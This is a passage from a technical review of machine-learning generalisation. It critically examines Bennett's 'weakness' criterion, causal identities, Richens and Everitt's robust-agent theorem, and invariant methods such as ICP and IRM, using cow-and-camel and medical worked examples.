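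The negative correlation for sharpness means that sharper networks generalised worse, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts, although Bennett treats it as a failure of that hypothesis. The figures also do not separate the two measures very well. With 100 networks, the approximate 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and from 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness, ignoring the sign. The correlation of 0.374 for weakness accounts for only about 14% of the variation between the networks. Bennett also measured weakness without changing it, so another property could have produced both the weakness and the good generalisation.

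*Position* (2025) tested popular measures that are supposed to predict generalisation, including estimates of flatness and the size of the weights. Mild changes to the training settings altered what many of these measures predicted, even when the networks' accuracy stayed stable. Comparing networks that were all trained the same way cannot show whether predictions based on weakness would also change with the training settings.

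Independent work gives some support to Bennett's case against flatness, but not to his case for weakness. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find flat minima, often improves generalisation. *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that these improvements frequently come with an increase in sharpness, and suggests that a sharper minimum can reflect a more complex function that suits the task. However, in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) defend flatness as a requirement for generalisation, based on grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Bennett speculated in 2023 that optimising for weakness might induce grokking.

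These experiments do not directly test the use of spurious features. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each draw their training and test images from the same source, so we cannot infer from a correlation between weakness and test accuracy which kind of feature weaker networks use.

### Training on the best of several outputs

The August 2026 study of generative models builds on Explorative Modeling, a training method that Alexi Gladstone and colleagues described earlier that year. For each training example, the model generates K candidates, and the update uses only the candidate closest to the example. Because the others aren't penalised, training pushes the model less strongly towards one common answer.

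Suppose a prompt has two equally common good answers. With K = 1, a model that always gives the first answer matches the training example half the time, and so does a model that picks between the two at random. With K = 2, the first model still matches half the time, while the second misses only if both of its attempts are wrong, so it matches with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. Bennett proves a general version. If a model spreads its attempts evenly over *a* of *m* equally likely answers, the chance that at least one of K attempts matches is

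(a/m) × [1 − (1 − 1/a)^K]

For K = 1 this is always 1/m. For any larger K it rises with *a*, so the training objective favours models that permit more of the correct answers.

To see whether real training behaves like this, Bennett trained 144 small networks, twelve for each combination of six values of K from 1 to 32 and two distributions of targets. All twelve possible outputs were valid. After training, he drew 240 outputs from each network for each of 4,096 inputs and counted the number, a, of the twelve that appeared. His score was the average of log(2^a − 1), the logarithm of one context's factor in the weakness formula.

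When all targets were equally likely, the networks reached all twelve outputs, the maximum, by K = 16. When the target frequencies depended on the input, weakness was higher at every step from K = 2 onwards than at K = 1, by 5.03 at K = 8 and 8.21 at K = 32. These increases are large, since the highest possible score is log 4,095, or about 8.32.

Some of the increase under uniform targets may have little to do with breadth. The rise between K = 1 and K = 32 equals the largest possible score, so the networks must have scored zero at K = 1. Bennett gave a zero both to networks with one valid output and to networks with none. With squared-error loss and K = 1, the best response to twelve equally likely targets is their average. That average lies about 0.96 from each target, and Bennett counted an output as valid only if it was within 0.64 of one. The networks at K = 1 were therefore probably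 producing no valid outputs.

In the runs with input-dependent targets, the weakest networks were not the most accurate. The chance that one of eight attempts matched the target rose from 0.320 at K = 1 to 0.711 at K = 8, then fell to 0.649 at K = 32, although weakness kept increasing. Bennett attributes the fall to how the networks distributed probability among the outputs they permitted.

He also simulated future demands and checked how closely the networks' compatibility matched the prediction of his Theorem 8. The largest discrepancy was 0.0022. He drew the demands from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so this result checks the calculation but is not evidence about the demands that a deployed model will face.

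### Choosing between trained generators

Bennett then asked whether weakness could help choose among networks that were already trained. He built 30 synthetic "worlds", each with twelve possible outputs. He drew the training data from a distribution in which output frequencies fell steeply, from about 52% for the most common output to about 1% for the rarest. The new test data had the same outputs in equal proportions.

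Each world had 48 candidate networks, which differed in K, training length and random details. The standard selector took the network that did best on held-out data with the training frequencies. Bennett's selector first kept the networks within 3% of the best score on those data, then ranked them by a formula based mainly on weakness. He fitted the formula on 24 other worlds and fixed it before running the final 30.

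| Average over 30 worlds | Standard selector | Selector using weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on the balanced test data | 0.317 | 0.389 |
| Hit rate on data like the training data | 0.787 | 0.765 |
| Outputs in use, out of 12 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| K of the chosen network | 8 in all 30 | 16 in 29, 8 in 1 |
| Training updates | 2,333 | 1,708 |
| K × updates | 18,667 | 26,667 |

A hit means at least one of eight attempts matched the target. The selector using weakness did better in 29 of the 30 worlds, with an average gain of 0.072 (95% interval 0.066 to 0.076), but did slightly worse on data like the training data.

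Much of this gain follows from the way the test works. Bennett proves in the same paper that when all valid outputs are equally likely, the hit rate equals the average number of different valid outputs among the attempts, divided by the number of valid outputs. With twelve valid outputs, a hit rate of 0.389 means about 4.7 different ones in eight attempts, and 0.317 means about 3.8. So Bennett selected networks for the variety of their outputs and then scored them on that variety. A generator that ignored its input and picked one of the twelve outputs at random would score 1 − (11/12)⁸, or about 0.50, which is higher than the score of either selector.

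The comparison was also uneven. Bennett's selector could examine 256 inputs from the test distribution, without their labels, while the standard selector saw none. Bennett's selector also measured weakness from the same 240 outputs per input that he later used to calculate the hit rate, so a network whose sample happened to be varied would score well on both measures. The networks it chose had used about 43% more computation, estimated as K times the number of updates.

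Bennett acknowledges this, and after seeing the results he ran a check that removed the difference in computation by comparing only networks with the same K (16 or 32) and the same number of updates. Selecting by weakness still helped in all 30 worlds, but the average gain was 0.006, about 9% of the original gain. Each choice in this check was among four networks instead of 48, which left less room for improvement. Even so, most of the original gain probably came from choosing a larger K, which doesn't require measuring weakness.

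The shift in this experiment changed how often each output was correct. According to Bennett's description of the worlds, he drew the labels without reference to the input, so the correct output did not depend on any feature, and a network had no causal or spurious features to tell apart.

Even in a task that did have both, scoring the best of several attempts would also make it hard to distinguish a model whose rule determines the answer from one whose rule merely allows it. Given eight attempts at labelling a cow on sand, a model that follows the permissive rule and guesses would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%, almost as often as a model that classifies by shape. The test would still expose the background rule, which never answers "cow". Scoring the best attempt may be acceptable for image generation, where a user can pick from several results, but a classifier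 has to give one answer.

All three sets of experiments come from Bennett, and nobody appears to have published an independent replication of any of them. Bennett has made the code for the arithmetic trials public in *Technical Appendices*, and a software index lists no forks (copies made by other programmers to work on). Code also accompanies the August study, in which Bennett calls for a replication that measures weakness and success on separate outputs and fixes K and the length of training in advance. Bennett has started a larger test that applies weakness during training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but the August paper contains no results from it.

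## From correct behaviour to causes

Bennett's experiments did not record which features a model used, so his claim that weak policies identify causes rests on argument. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) writes that the weakest correct policies are the most likely to be the "causal intermediary" between inputs and outputs, meaning a statement that implies the output when combined with the input. Every correct policy is a possible intermediary, so both the shape rule and the background rule qualify for the training pictures of cows and camels. Weakness ranks the two rules equally, so it cannot determine which one produced the labels, which depends on facts about the world.

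The paper he cites in support addresses the narrower problem of how a learner distinguishes what it has done from what it has merely seen.

### Seeing a raincoat and forcing one on

Bennett (2023), in *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness*, imagines a man, Larry, who wears a raincoat exactly when it rains. Someone who has only watched Larry will conclude that

P(rain | coat) = 1

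Larry's raincoat is a sound basis for forecasting rain, but forcing him to wear it will not make it rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish observation from intervention. P(rain | do(coat)) is the probability of rain when somebody outside the system puts the coat on Larry, whatever the weather.

Calculating this probability requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The probability of a whole situation is then the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. Setting a variable by intervention removes its factor from the product, because the variable no longer depends on its usual causes.

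Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and Larry wears his coat on exactly those days. A graph with an arrow from rain to coat fits this record perfectly, but so does one with an arrow from coat to rain, and watching Larry for another ten years would not distinguish them. They make different predictions about what happens if he is forced to wear the coat. The first graph writes the joint probability as P(rain) × P(coat | rain). Forcing the coat on deletes the second factor, so the chance of rain stays at 30%. The second graph writes it as P(coat) × P(rain | coat). Forcing the coat on now deletes P(coat) and leaves P(rain | coat), so rain is certain.

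Bennett shows that a learner can manage without a special operator. He adds a variable for whether somebody forced Larry to wear the coat, a device that A. P. Dawid had already published in 2002. If nobody did, the coat still indicates rain with certainty, and if somebody did, the chance of rain is the usual 30%. But a variable like this is an abstraction that someone has to supply in advance, and Bennett wants the learner to build it. He therefore returns to statements in the learner's own vocabulary. Let c be "Larry put on a raincoat" and let a be "Larry put on a raincoat because we forced him to". His definition has two parts:

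- If a is an intervention that forces c, then c ⊆ a, so a contains everything in c.
- The learner can distinguish the intervention from the observation only if c ⊂ a, so that a also contains something more.

He calls the remainder, a − c, the identity of whoever intervened, and any nonempty part of it can also serve as an identity. But a statement can contain c and something more without being an intervention, as "Larry put on a raincoat on a Tuesday" does.

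Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, give a stricter definition in their March 2026 version, which compares many episodes. Let INT be a set of episodes in which some party intervened, and OBS a set of matched episodes in which it did not. A causal identity is a statement c that every member of INT contains and no member of OBS contains:

c ⊆ i for every i in INT, and c ⊈ o for every o in OBS

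They compare it to a "do tag" because adding it to a description of an event gives a statement that fits the interventions but none of the observations. An organism will construct one only if it can express it in its vocabulary and needs it to survive.

### An animal that moves its eyes

An image slides across an animal's retina when the animal moves its eyes or when something in the scene moves. Biologists call the sensory effects of an animal's own movement reafference, and Bennett and colleagues compare causal identities to reafference. The following example applies their definition but is not theirs.

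Suppose the animal's vocabulary has three programs: s (the image slides), m (a signal has gone to the eye muscles) and d (it is daylight). Any combination of them can be true. The animal moves its eyes once by day and once at night, so INT contains {s, m, d} and {s, m}. It also watches a branch sway by day and another at night, so OBS contains {s, d} and {s}.

The interventions share s and m, but s also appears in the observations. That leaves two causal identities, {m} with 4 completions and {s, m} with 2. A preference for weakness therefore selects {m}, the muscle signal, which is the right answer.

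Now suppose the animal has moved its eyes only by day and watched branches only at night. INT contains {s, m, d} and OBS contains {s}. Six statements satisfy the definition, and the weakest are {m} and {d}, with 4 completions each. Daylight is a spurious sign of the animal's own movement, yet it scores as well as the muscle signal. Daylight scores higher if the vocabulary has a fourth program for the eyes being at rest. That program cannot be true together with m, so {d} has 6 completions while {m} still has 4.

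Bennett and colleagues report a proof that a learner that maximises weakness selects a minimal causal identity, one with no superfluous programs. Because {d} is minimal, the result doesn't guarantee that the tag tracks who acted. The criterion could not correct this mistake, but more varied experience would. For example, if the learner observed one branch swaying in daylight, {s, d} would join OBS and {d} would no longer be absent from the observations.

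A causal identity also differs from the do-operator. Given a causal graph, the do-operator predicts the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out, whereas a causal identity records that an intervention took place and leaves the learner to find out its effect.

Only some of this requires data from interventions. A vocabulary can contain the distinction before anyone has acted. But the learner cannot find the tag until INT contains episodes, and it cannot estimate the chance of rain on days when somebody forces the coat on Larry unless it has seen such days or already knows the graph. Something must also sort the episodes into INT and OBS. Bennett and colleagues sort an organism's history by whether the other party affected the organism, so their sorting already relies on a causal fact. An animal can easily identify its own movements because a muscle signal accompanies them, but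 a photograph of a cow comes with no similar signal.

### From the tag back to weakness

Bennett connects these definitions to weakness through two premises. The first is that choosing the weakest correct policy maximises the chance of generalising. The second is that a learner that acts on the world cannot make accurate inferences if it confuses observing an event with having caused it. He concludes that if the first premise is true, a learner that maximises weakness will distinguish observing an event from causing it.

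The premise about weakness may well be false, since its published proof has the counting gap described earlier. Even a sound proof would not be enough, because the premise is about an average over all tasks, and Bennett applies it to tasks where only policies that make the distinction can generalise. A policy with the best average can still fail on a particular task, as the permissive rule does once a cow on sand appears.

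Bennett and colleagues rely instead on the two preconditions in an informal proof sketch. They assume that an organism can express a causal identity for itself and must learn it to stay alive, and they conclude that an organism that maximises weakness will learn it. But under those assumptions, any organism that stays alive has learned it, whatever criterion it used. They would need to show that maximising weakness keeps the organism alive, and for this they rely on the same disputed premise.

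Bennett's approach does address where the variables in a causal graph come from, which the do-operator leaves open. Somebody must choose coats and rain as the variables to connect before Pearl's calculation can begin.

### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent copes with many changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment. This result does not depend on how the agent chose its policy.

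The agent makes one decision, based on partial information, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. Its regret is how much less utility it gets on average than the best possible policy would. The distribution shifts are interventions that change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or moving an object a set distance, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Handling unknown shifts is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

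If the agent has zero regret under every such mixture, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all variables that affect the utility, including those that affect it only by informing the agent's decision. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine them only approximately. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

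The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not change the environmental variables that determine its utility. Labelling a picture meets this condition, but steering a robot usually does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but do not prove it.
- The best policy must depend on the distribution of the environment's variables.
- The variables must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all, and whoever reconstructs the model must know the utility function.
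- The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where changing a variable alters the spread of the utility but never its average.

The theorem does not apply to the strict cow and camel example, because the example fails the condition about the best policy. If the agent can see an animal's shape and shape determines the correct label, answering by shape is optimal under every distribution. The agent can therefore be perfectly robust without knowing anything about how animals and backgrounds are related.

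### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The theorem applies if we hide the animal behind a screen. Suppose the agent normally sees only the ground, and earns 1 for naming the animal correctly and 0 otherwise. Cows make up 80% of the animals. Cows always walk to grass and camels to sand, so the animal determines the ground, not the other way round.

An observer wants to know how likely the agent thinks a cow is when somebody lays grass behind the screen. During the test the agent cannot see the ground, but it knows what the experimenter has done. The procedure, adapted from Richens and Everitt, is as follows:

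1. The experimenter lays grass. An agent with the right causal model still gives a cow a probability of 0.8, and answers "cow".
2. The experimenter introduces a lottery. With probability q she only lays grass, and otherwise she also replaces the animal with a camel. The agent knows q but not the outcome. The probability of a cow is now 0.8q.
3. "Cow" is the better answer as long as 0.8q is above one half, so the agent switches to "camel" when q falls below 0.625.
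4. If the agent switches at q*, its probability for a cow after somebody lays grass must be 1/(2q*). Here that is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

An agent that confused laying grass with seeing grass would be certain of a cow and would switch at 0.5. If the experimenter laid sand, it would answer "camel" even though 80% of the animals were still cows, and its regret would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A tight enough bound on regret therefore rules out this agent.

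Repeating the test with sand gives 0.8 again for the agent with the right model, so in that model the ground doesn't affect the animal. To build the whole graph, Richens and Everitt fix every variable except one, then change the fixed variables one at a time. If changing a variable alters the distribution of the free one, they add an arrow between the two. They also ran a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how its errors depended on the agent's regret.

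The robust agent in this example still uses the ground. When nobody has interfered, it can be certain from seeing grass that the animal is a cow, and without that information it would be right only 80% of the time. Unlike an agent that relies on a shortcut, it stops trusting the ground once it knows that somebody laid it. The theorem therefore implies that a robust agent knows how a spurious feature comes to be predictive, and such an agent can still use that feature.

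"Learned" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model, so anyone with access to all of them could compute the model. A huge table listing the best answer for every shift would therefore count as having learned the model. The theorem does not locate a causal model, or any particular feature, inside a network.

Evidence about the inside of a network has to come from elsewhere. Richens and Everitt cite work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

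The theorem also does not cover some shifts. Richens and Everitt note that interventions do not naturally describe selection bias, where the way data are selected distorts the correlations. Selection bias can produce spurious features. For example, photographers might create a correlation between cows and grass just by preferring pictures of cows in meadows.

### How little one environment reveals

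Testing an agent in a single environment shows an observer only one policy. Because the test doesn't vary a lottery, the observer has no point at which the agent switches decisions, and so can't calculate a probability from it. Low regret in that environment is compatible with very different causal models, just as Larry's habits are compatible with a causal arrow in either direction.

A learning method that guarantees low regret when the features or labels shift must be able to determine whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Richens and Everitt point out that training data from one distribution are not enough to determine this without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new setting can help because, if the labels cause the features, a shift in the labels will usually shift the features too.

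Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can infer from one environment. They assume that an agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the results of every available decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

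Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome Y, which is 0 or 1. Blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome, and Z is 1 for 40% of the patients in training. The hospital wants to use the system for new patients taking another drug that fixes Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything observable in training but favour different treatments for the new patients.

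| Setting | Average outcome, treatment 0 | Average outcome, treatment 1 | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Z fixed at 1, according to model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Z fixed at 1, according to model B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The other drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients whose Z is already 1, so the training results still apply to them. For the other 60%, the data contain no results with Z at 1, and a grounded model could predict anything. Under treatment 0, the 40% contribute 0.2 to the average outcome, so the average could be from 0.2 to 0.8. Under treatment 1, they contribute 0.4, so it could be from 0.4 to 1. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

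In the simplest case, their first theorem states that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when the top of its range is below the bottom of another decision's range. Ruling out a decision is easier if the intervention creates a situation that was common in training. Suppose Z had been 1 for 90% of patients, and treatment 1 had worked for 80% of those and treatment 0 for 20%. Treatment 1 would then be worth at least 0.72 and treatment 0 at most 0.28, so the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1.

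Pictures of a cow on sand are at the opposite extreme. As they become rarer in training, the range for each answer approaches the full interval from 0 to 1, and the observer can learn almost nothing from the agent's behaviour on other pictures. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

These limits apply even though the medical system knows the exact effects of its own treatments. Similarly, an animal could identify the effects of its own movements perfectly without learning what would happen if something else changed its surroundings.

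The assumption that an agent maximises expected utility under a coherent model is also a strong one. A network that has learned a shortcut may not behave that way, and could then make a decision that the theorem rules out. The uncertainty about a trained network may therefore be greater than these ranges.

### Judging a single feature

Suppose researchers find that a trained network detects grass, and they want to know whether this feature is causal for the label "cow". A high weakness score would not help them, because the score depends on how much the network permits, not on why. Finding a causal identity in the network would show that it distinguishes pictures in which somebody moved the cow from pictures in which nobody did, but not that it represents whether the move affects the label.

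If the theorem's conditions hold, low regret across a sufficiently rich set of shifts would justify the stronger conclusion that the network's answers carry correct information about how grass and cows are related. This conclusion is about the answers as a whole, so the grass detector might still contribute to them, for instance when fog hides the animal. If the researchers have tested the network only on cows in meadows, they cannot draw this conclusion, however accurate the network was.

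Researchers can test a single feature without reconstructing a complete causal model. For example, they can replace the grass in an image with sand and check separately whether the correct label changes and whether the network's answer changes.

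## Features that stay reliable across environments

Nobody can move the animals in photographs that already exist, but comparing photographs from several places can partly make up for this. If cows stand on grass less often in one country than in another, the two collections differ much as they would if somebody had moved some of the cows. The invariance criterion uses such differences. It keeps a set of features S if the correct output Y has the same distribution, given those features, in every environment:

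P_e(Y | S) = P_e′(Y | S), for all environments e and e′

If the mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes is the same in every environment, then the distribution of Y given all those causes is also the same, while Y's relation to any other feature can change.

### Testing every subset of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this reasoning into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. The procedure works on tables of named variables, such as the activity of different genes. Its main version assumes that Y is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise.

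1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, predict Y from that subset by linear regression.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they differ by more than chance allows.
3. Report only the features that belong to every accepted subset.

The chain from the start of this report, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows why the last step is needed. Suppose both noise terms have variance 1, and X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. With unlimited data, the tests give these results.

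| Features used | Coefficients in each environment | Error variance in each environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2 and 5 | rejected |
| X₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | accepted |
| X₂ | 2/3 and 5/6 | 2/3 and 5/6 | rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | ½ each, in both | ½ and ½ | accepted |

The subset with both features passes even though X₂ is spurious, because X₂ arises from Y in the same way in both environments. X₁ is the only feature that appears in both accepted subsets, so the procedure returns X₁ alone.

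If S* is the set of true direct causes, Ŝ is the reported set and α is the significance level of the tests, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure tests subsets of features, including S*, the set of true causes, and reports only the features common to every subset that passes. If S* passes, every reported feature must therefore belong to S*. A valid test wrongly rejects S* with a probability of at most α, so at α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a cause. The researcher does not need to know what changed between the environments or which variables the changes affected.

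However, the procedure can miss causes without violating the guarantee, and it often reports none. With a single environment nothing can vary, so the empty subset passes and the intersection is empty. The guarantee also assumes that no environment intervenes on Y itself, and Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no hidden variable influences Y. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the procedure fails on their version of the chain, where the noise in Y differs between environments. The spread of the regression's errors then differs between environments even when the regression uses only X₁, so the tests reject the correct subset. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets.

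### A cue that is right 90% of the time, then 10%

Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test called Colored MNIST, in which a digit's shape predicts its label moderately well and its colour predicts the label better, but only during training. The same percentages can be applied to pictures of cows and camels. Shape matches the label in 75% of pictures everywhere, with the mismatches occurring at random. Background matches the label in 90% of pictures from country A and 80% from country B, but in only 10% where the model will be used. Both labels are equally common, and for a given label, whether the shape matches is independent of whether the background does.

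| | Country A | Country B | A and B pooled | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Label agrees with background | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Label agrees with background when shape and background conflict | 75% | 57% | 65% | 4% |

Ordinary training pools the pictures and minimises the average error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. When shape and background conflict in the pooled data, the background is right 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the background. That rule scores 85% in training and 10% in use. Even a learner with no bias towards simple rules would choose it, because the background is the better predictor in the training data. In the strict version of the example the two rules tie, but here using shape raises the training error.

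The background fails the invariance criterion because its reliability drops from 90% to 80% between the countries. Shape and background together also fail, since the third row of the table differs between the countries. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because half the animals are cows in both countries. Invariant causal prediction would therefore report no causes here. To select shape, a learner must look for the most accurate of the invariant predictors.

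### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), does this without a list of named variables. It splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input such as an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R^e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

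subject to w minimising R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The constraint requires a single classifier w to be the best possible for each environment separately. If Φ passes on the background, the best classifier for country A gives it more weight than the best classifier for country B does, so no single w is best for both. A representation that passes on only the shape satisfies the constraint. One that passes on nothing also satisfies it, but has a higher loss, so minimising the sum of losses selects the shape representation.

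Solving this exactly is impractical, because checking any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at 1, and adds a penalty to the loss:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

The gradient shows whether the loss in environment e would fall if all the model's outputs were slightly larger or smaller. If it would, the model is not the best one for that environment. The number λ sets how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

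In the two-country example, let labels and features both be 1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and let the loss be squared error. The best pooled model that uses only the background multiplies it by 0.7. The best multiplier is 0.8 in country A and 0.6 in country B, so the gradients are −0.14 and 0.14, and their squares add up to about 0.039. The best model that uses only the shape multiplies it by 0.5, which is the best multiplier in both countries, so its penalty is zero. Summed over the two countries, the loss is 1.02 for the background model and 1.50 for the shape model. IRMv1 therefore ranks the shape model above this background model once λ exceeds about 12. If a model may use any weighted sum of the two features, the penalty is zero in both countries only when the background has a weight of zero.

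### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

minimise max_g R^g(f) over models f

Unlike IRM, minimising the worst group's loss does not test whether the relation between a feature and the label is stable. If the groups are the two countries, the background rule's worst accuracy is 80% and the shape rule's is 75%, so the method keeps the background rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, a model that minimises the worst environment's loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In any mixture of countries A and B, the background is right at least 80% of the time. The method therefore protects against changes in the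 mixture of training environments, but not against conditions outside their range.

The result changes if each group combines a label with a background. The background rule then scores 0% on cows on sand, while the shape rule scores 75% in all four groups, and no other rule scores higher on its worst group. But somebody has to record the background of every training picture, which they would only know to do if they already suspected that the background was a spurious feature.

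### When an unstable feature passes the test

A test for invariance cannot detect a spurious relation that holds equally in every environment. If the background predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both countries, it would pass the test, and IRM would select it over shape because it is more accurate. The way researchers divide the data therefore matters. Two random halves of one collection follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which relations vary. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the MNIST digit dataset lost information about such variation when its compilers shuffled together digits from different writers.

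Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can also do harm. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee holds if the dividing variable is not an effect of the label Y. Dividing photographs by their captions would break this condition, because captions depend on the label. Even shape would then appear to predict the label better in one half than the other.

With too few environments, several unstable features can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose pictures of cows average 1 for greenness and 3 for brightness in country A, and 3 and 1 in country B, while pictures of camels average the negatives of these numbers. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. If the noise is the same everywhere, the sum passes the test, and it may well predict the label better than shape does. But in a country where cows average −1 on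 both features, the sum would predict the wrong animal. A third training country with different averages, such as 1 and 1 for cows, would reveal that the sum is unstable.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) model each input as a function of some features whose relation to the label is fixed and d unstable features whose relation to it varies. They prove that if this function is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only unstable features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Images probably have far more unstable features than any dataset has environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a linear guarantee that required many environments, but reported that two were often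 enough in practice.

Non-linear models have a further problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the invariant one near the training data and like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. It satisfies the penalised objective almost perfectly because no training examples fall in the regions where it behaves like the ordinary one. If the unstable correlations reverse when the model is used, its accuracy is close to zero. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

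IRMv1's simplified penalty introduces a flaw of its own. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines the gap between the original constraint and the softened version. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) cites that paper's finding that IRMv1 can behave quite differently from IRM and fail on simple problems. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also reports a near-zero penalty for a predictor that was not invariant.

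This failure occurs in the cow and camel example if shape is right 90% of the time instead of 75%. A model that adds 0.625 times the shape to 0.331 times the background then has zero penalty, however reliable the background is. Its average training loss is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best model using only shape, so the mixture has the lower IRMv1 objective for any λ. When the background is right only 10% of the time, the mixture's loss rises to 0.76, while the shape model's stays at 0.36. The mixture would still assign the same labels as the shape model, because shape has the larger weight, but its confidence would be badly wrong. The penalty stays at zero because it measures only whether rescaling all the outputs together would reduce the loss. An unrestricted classifier on top could adjust each of the model's four output values separately, and the best adjustments would differ between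 the countries.

### Benchmarks where ordinary training did as well

Researchers test these methods on domain generalisation benchmarks, which supply data from several environments for training and hold back others for testing. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who helped propose IRM, ran a large comparison on image datasets. Nastl and Hardt (2024) recount in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that no method systematically beat ordinary training, and that Josh Gardner and colleagues later found much the same for tabular data.

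The failures above could explain these results, but so could the choice of test environments. According to Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact. In the cow and camel example, the background rule beats the shape rule in any test country where the background is right more than 75% of the time. Ordinary training would therefore come out ahead on a benchmark where that figure is 85% and look useless on one where it is 10%.

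Accuracy also doesn't fully measure whether a method finds causes. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) adds an invariance test to an algorithm that learns short logical rules. The new version identified more causal features than the original on four of six datasets and the same number on another, and its accuracy was not drastically different. Someone who wants to know which variables are causes might prefer the new version even if it predicts no better.

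### Should a model ignore features that are not causal?

Nastl and Hardt asked whether a model benefits from using only hand-picked causal features. They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural domains such as regions or groups of people. They sorted the features after consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they considered features such as education and past smoking clearly causal. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes.

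In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both familiar and new domains, within error bars. By the same measure, models that used the wider selection of causal features did better than those that used the narrow one. In seven tasks, models that used only clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Their accuracy fell at least as much as that of other models in new domains, except in one task where they predicted the most common label.

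On their own, the anti-causal features predicted about as well as a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did not strengthen the case for causal features. On the eight tasks with enough domains to run IRM and four related methods, none of the five methods improved on ordinary models trained with the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none significantly beat the full set. The few exceptions were in a task about predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is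 almost certainly a cause, so these exceptions don't support preferring causal features either.

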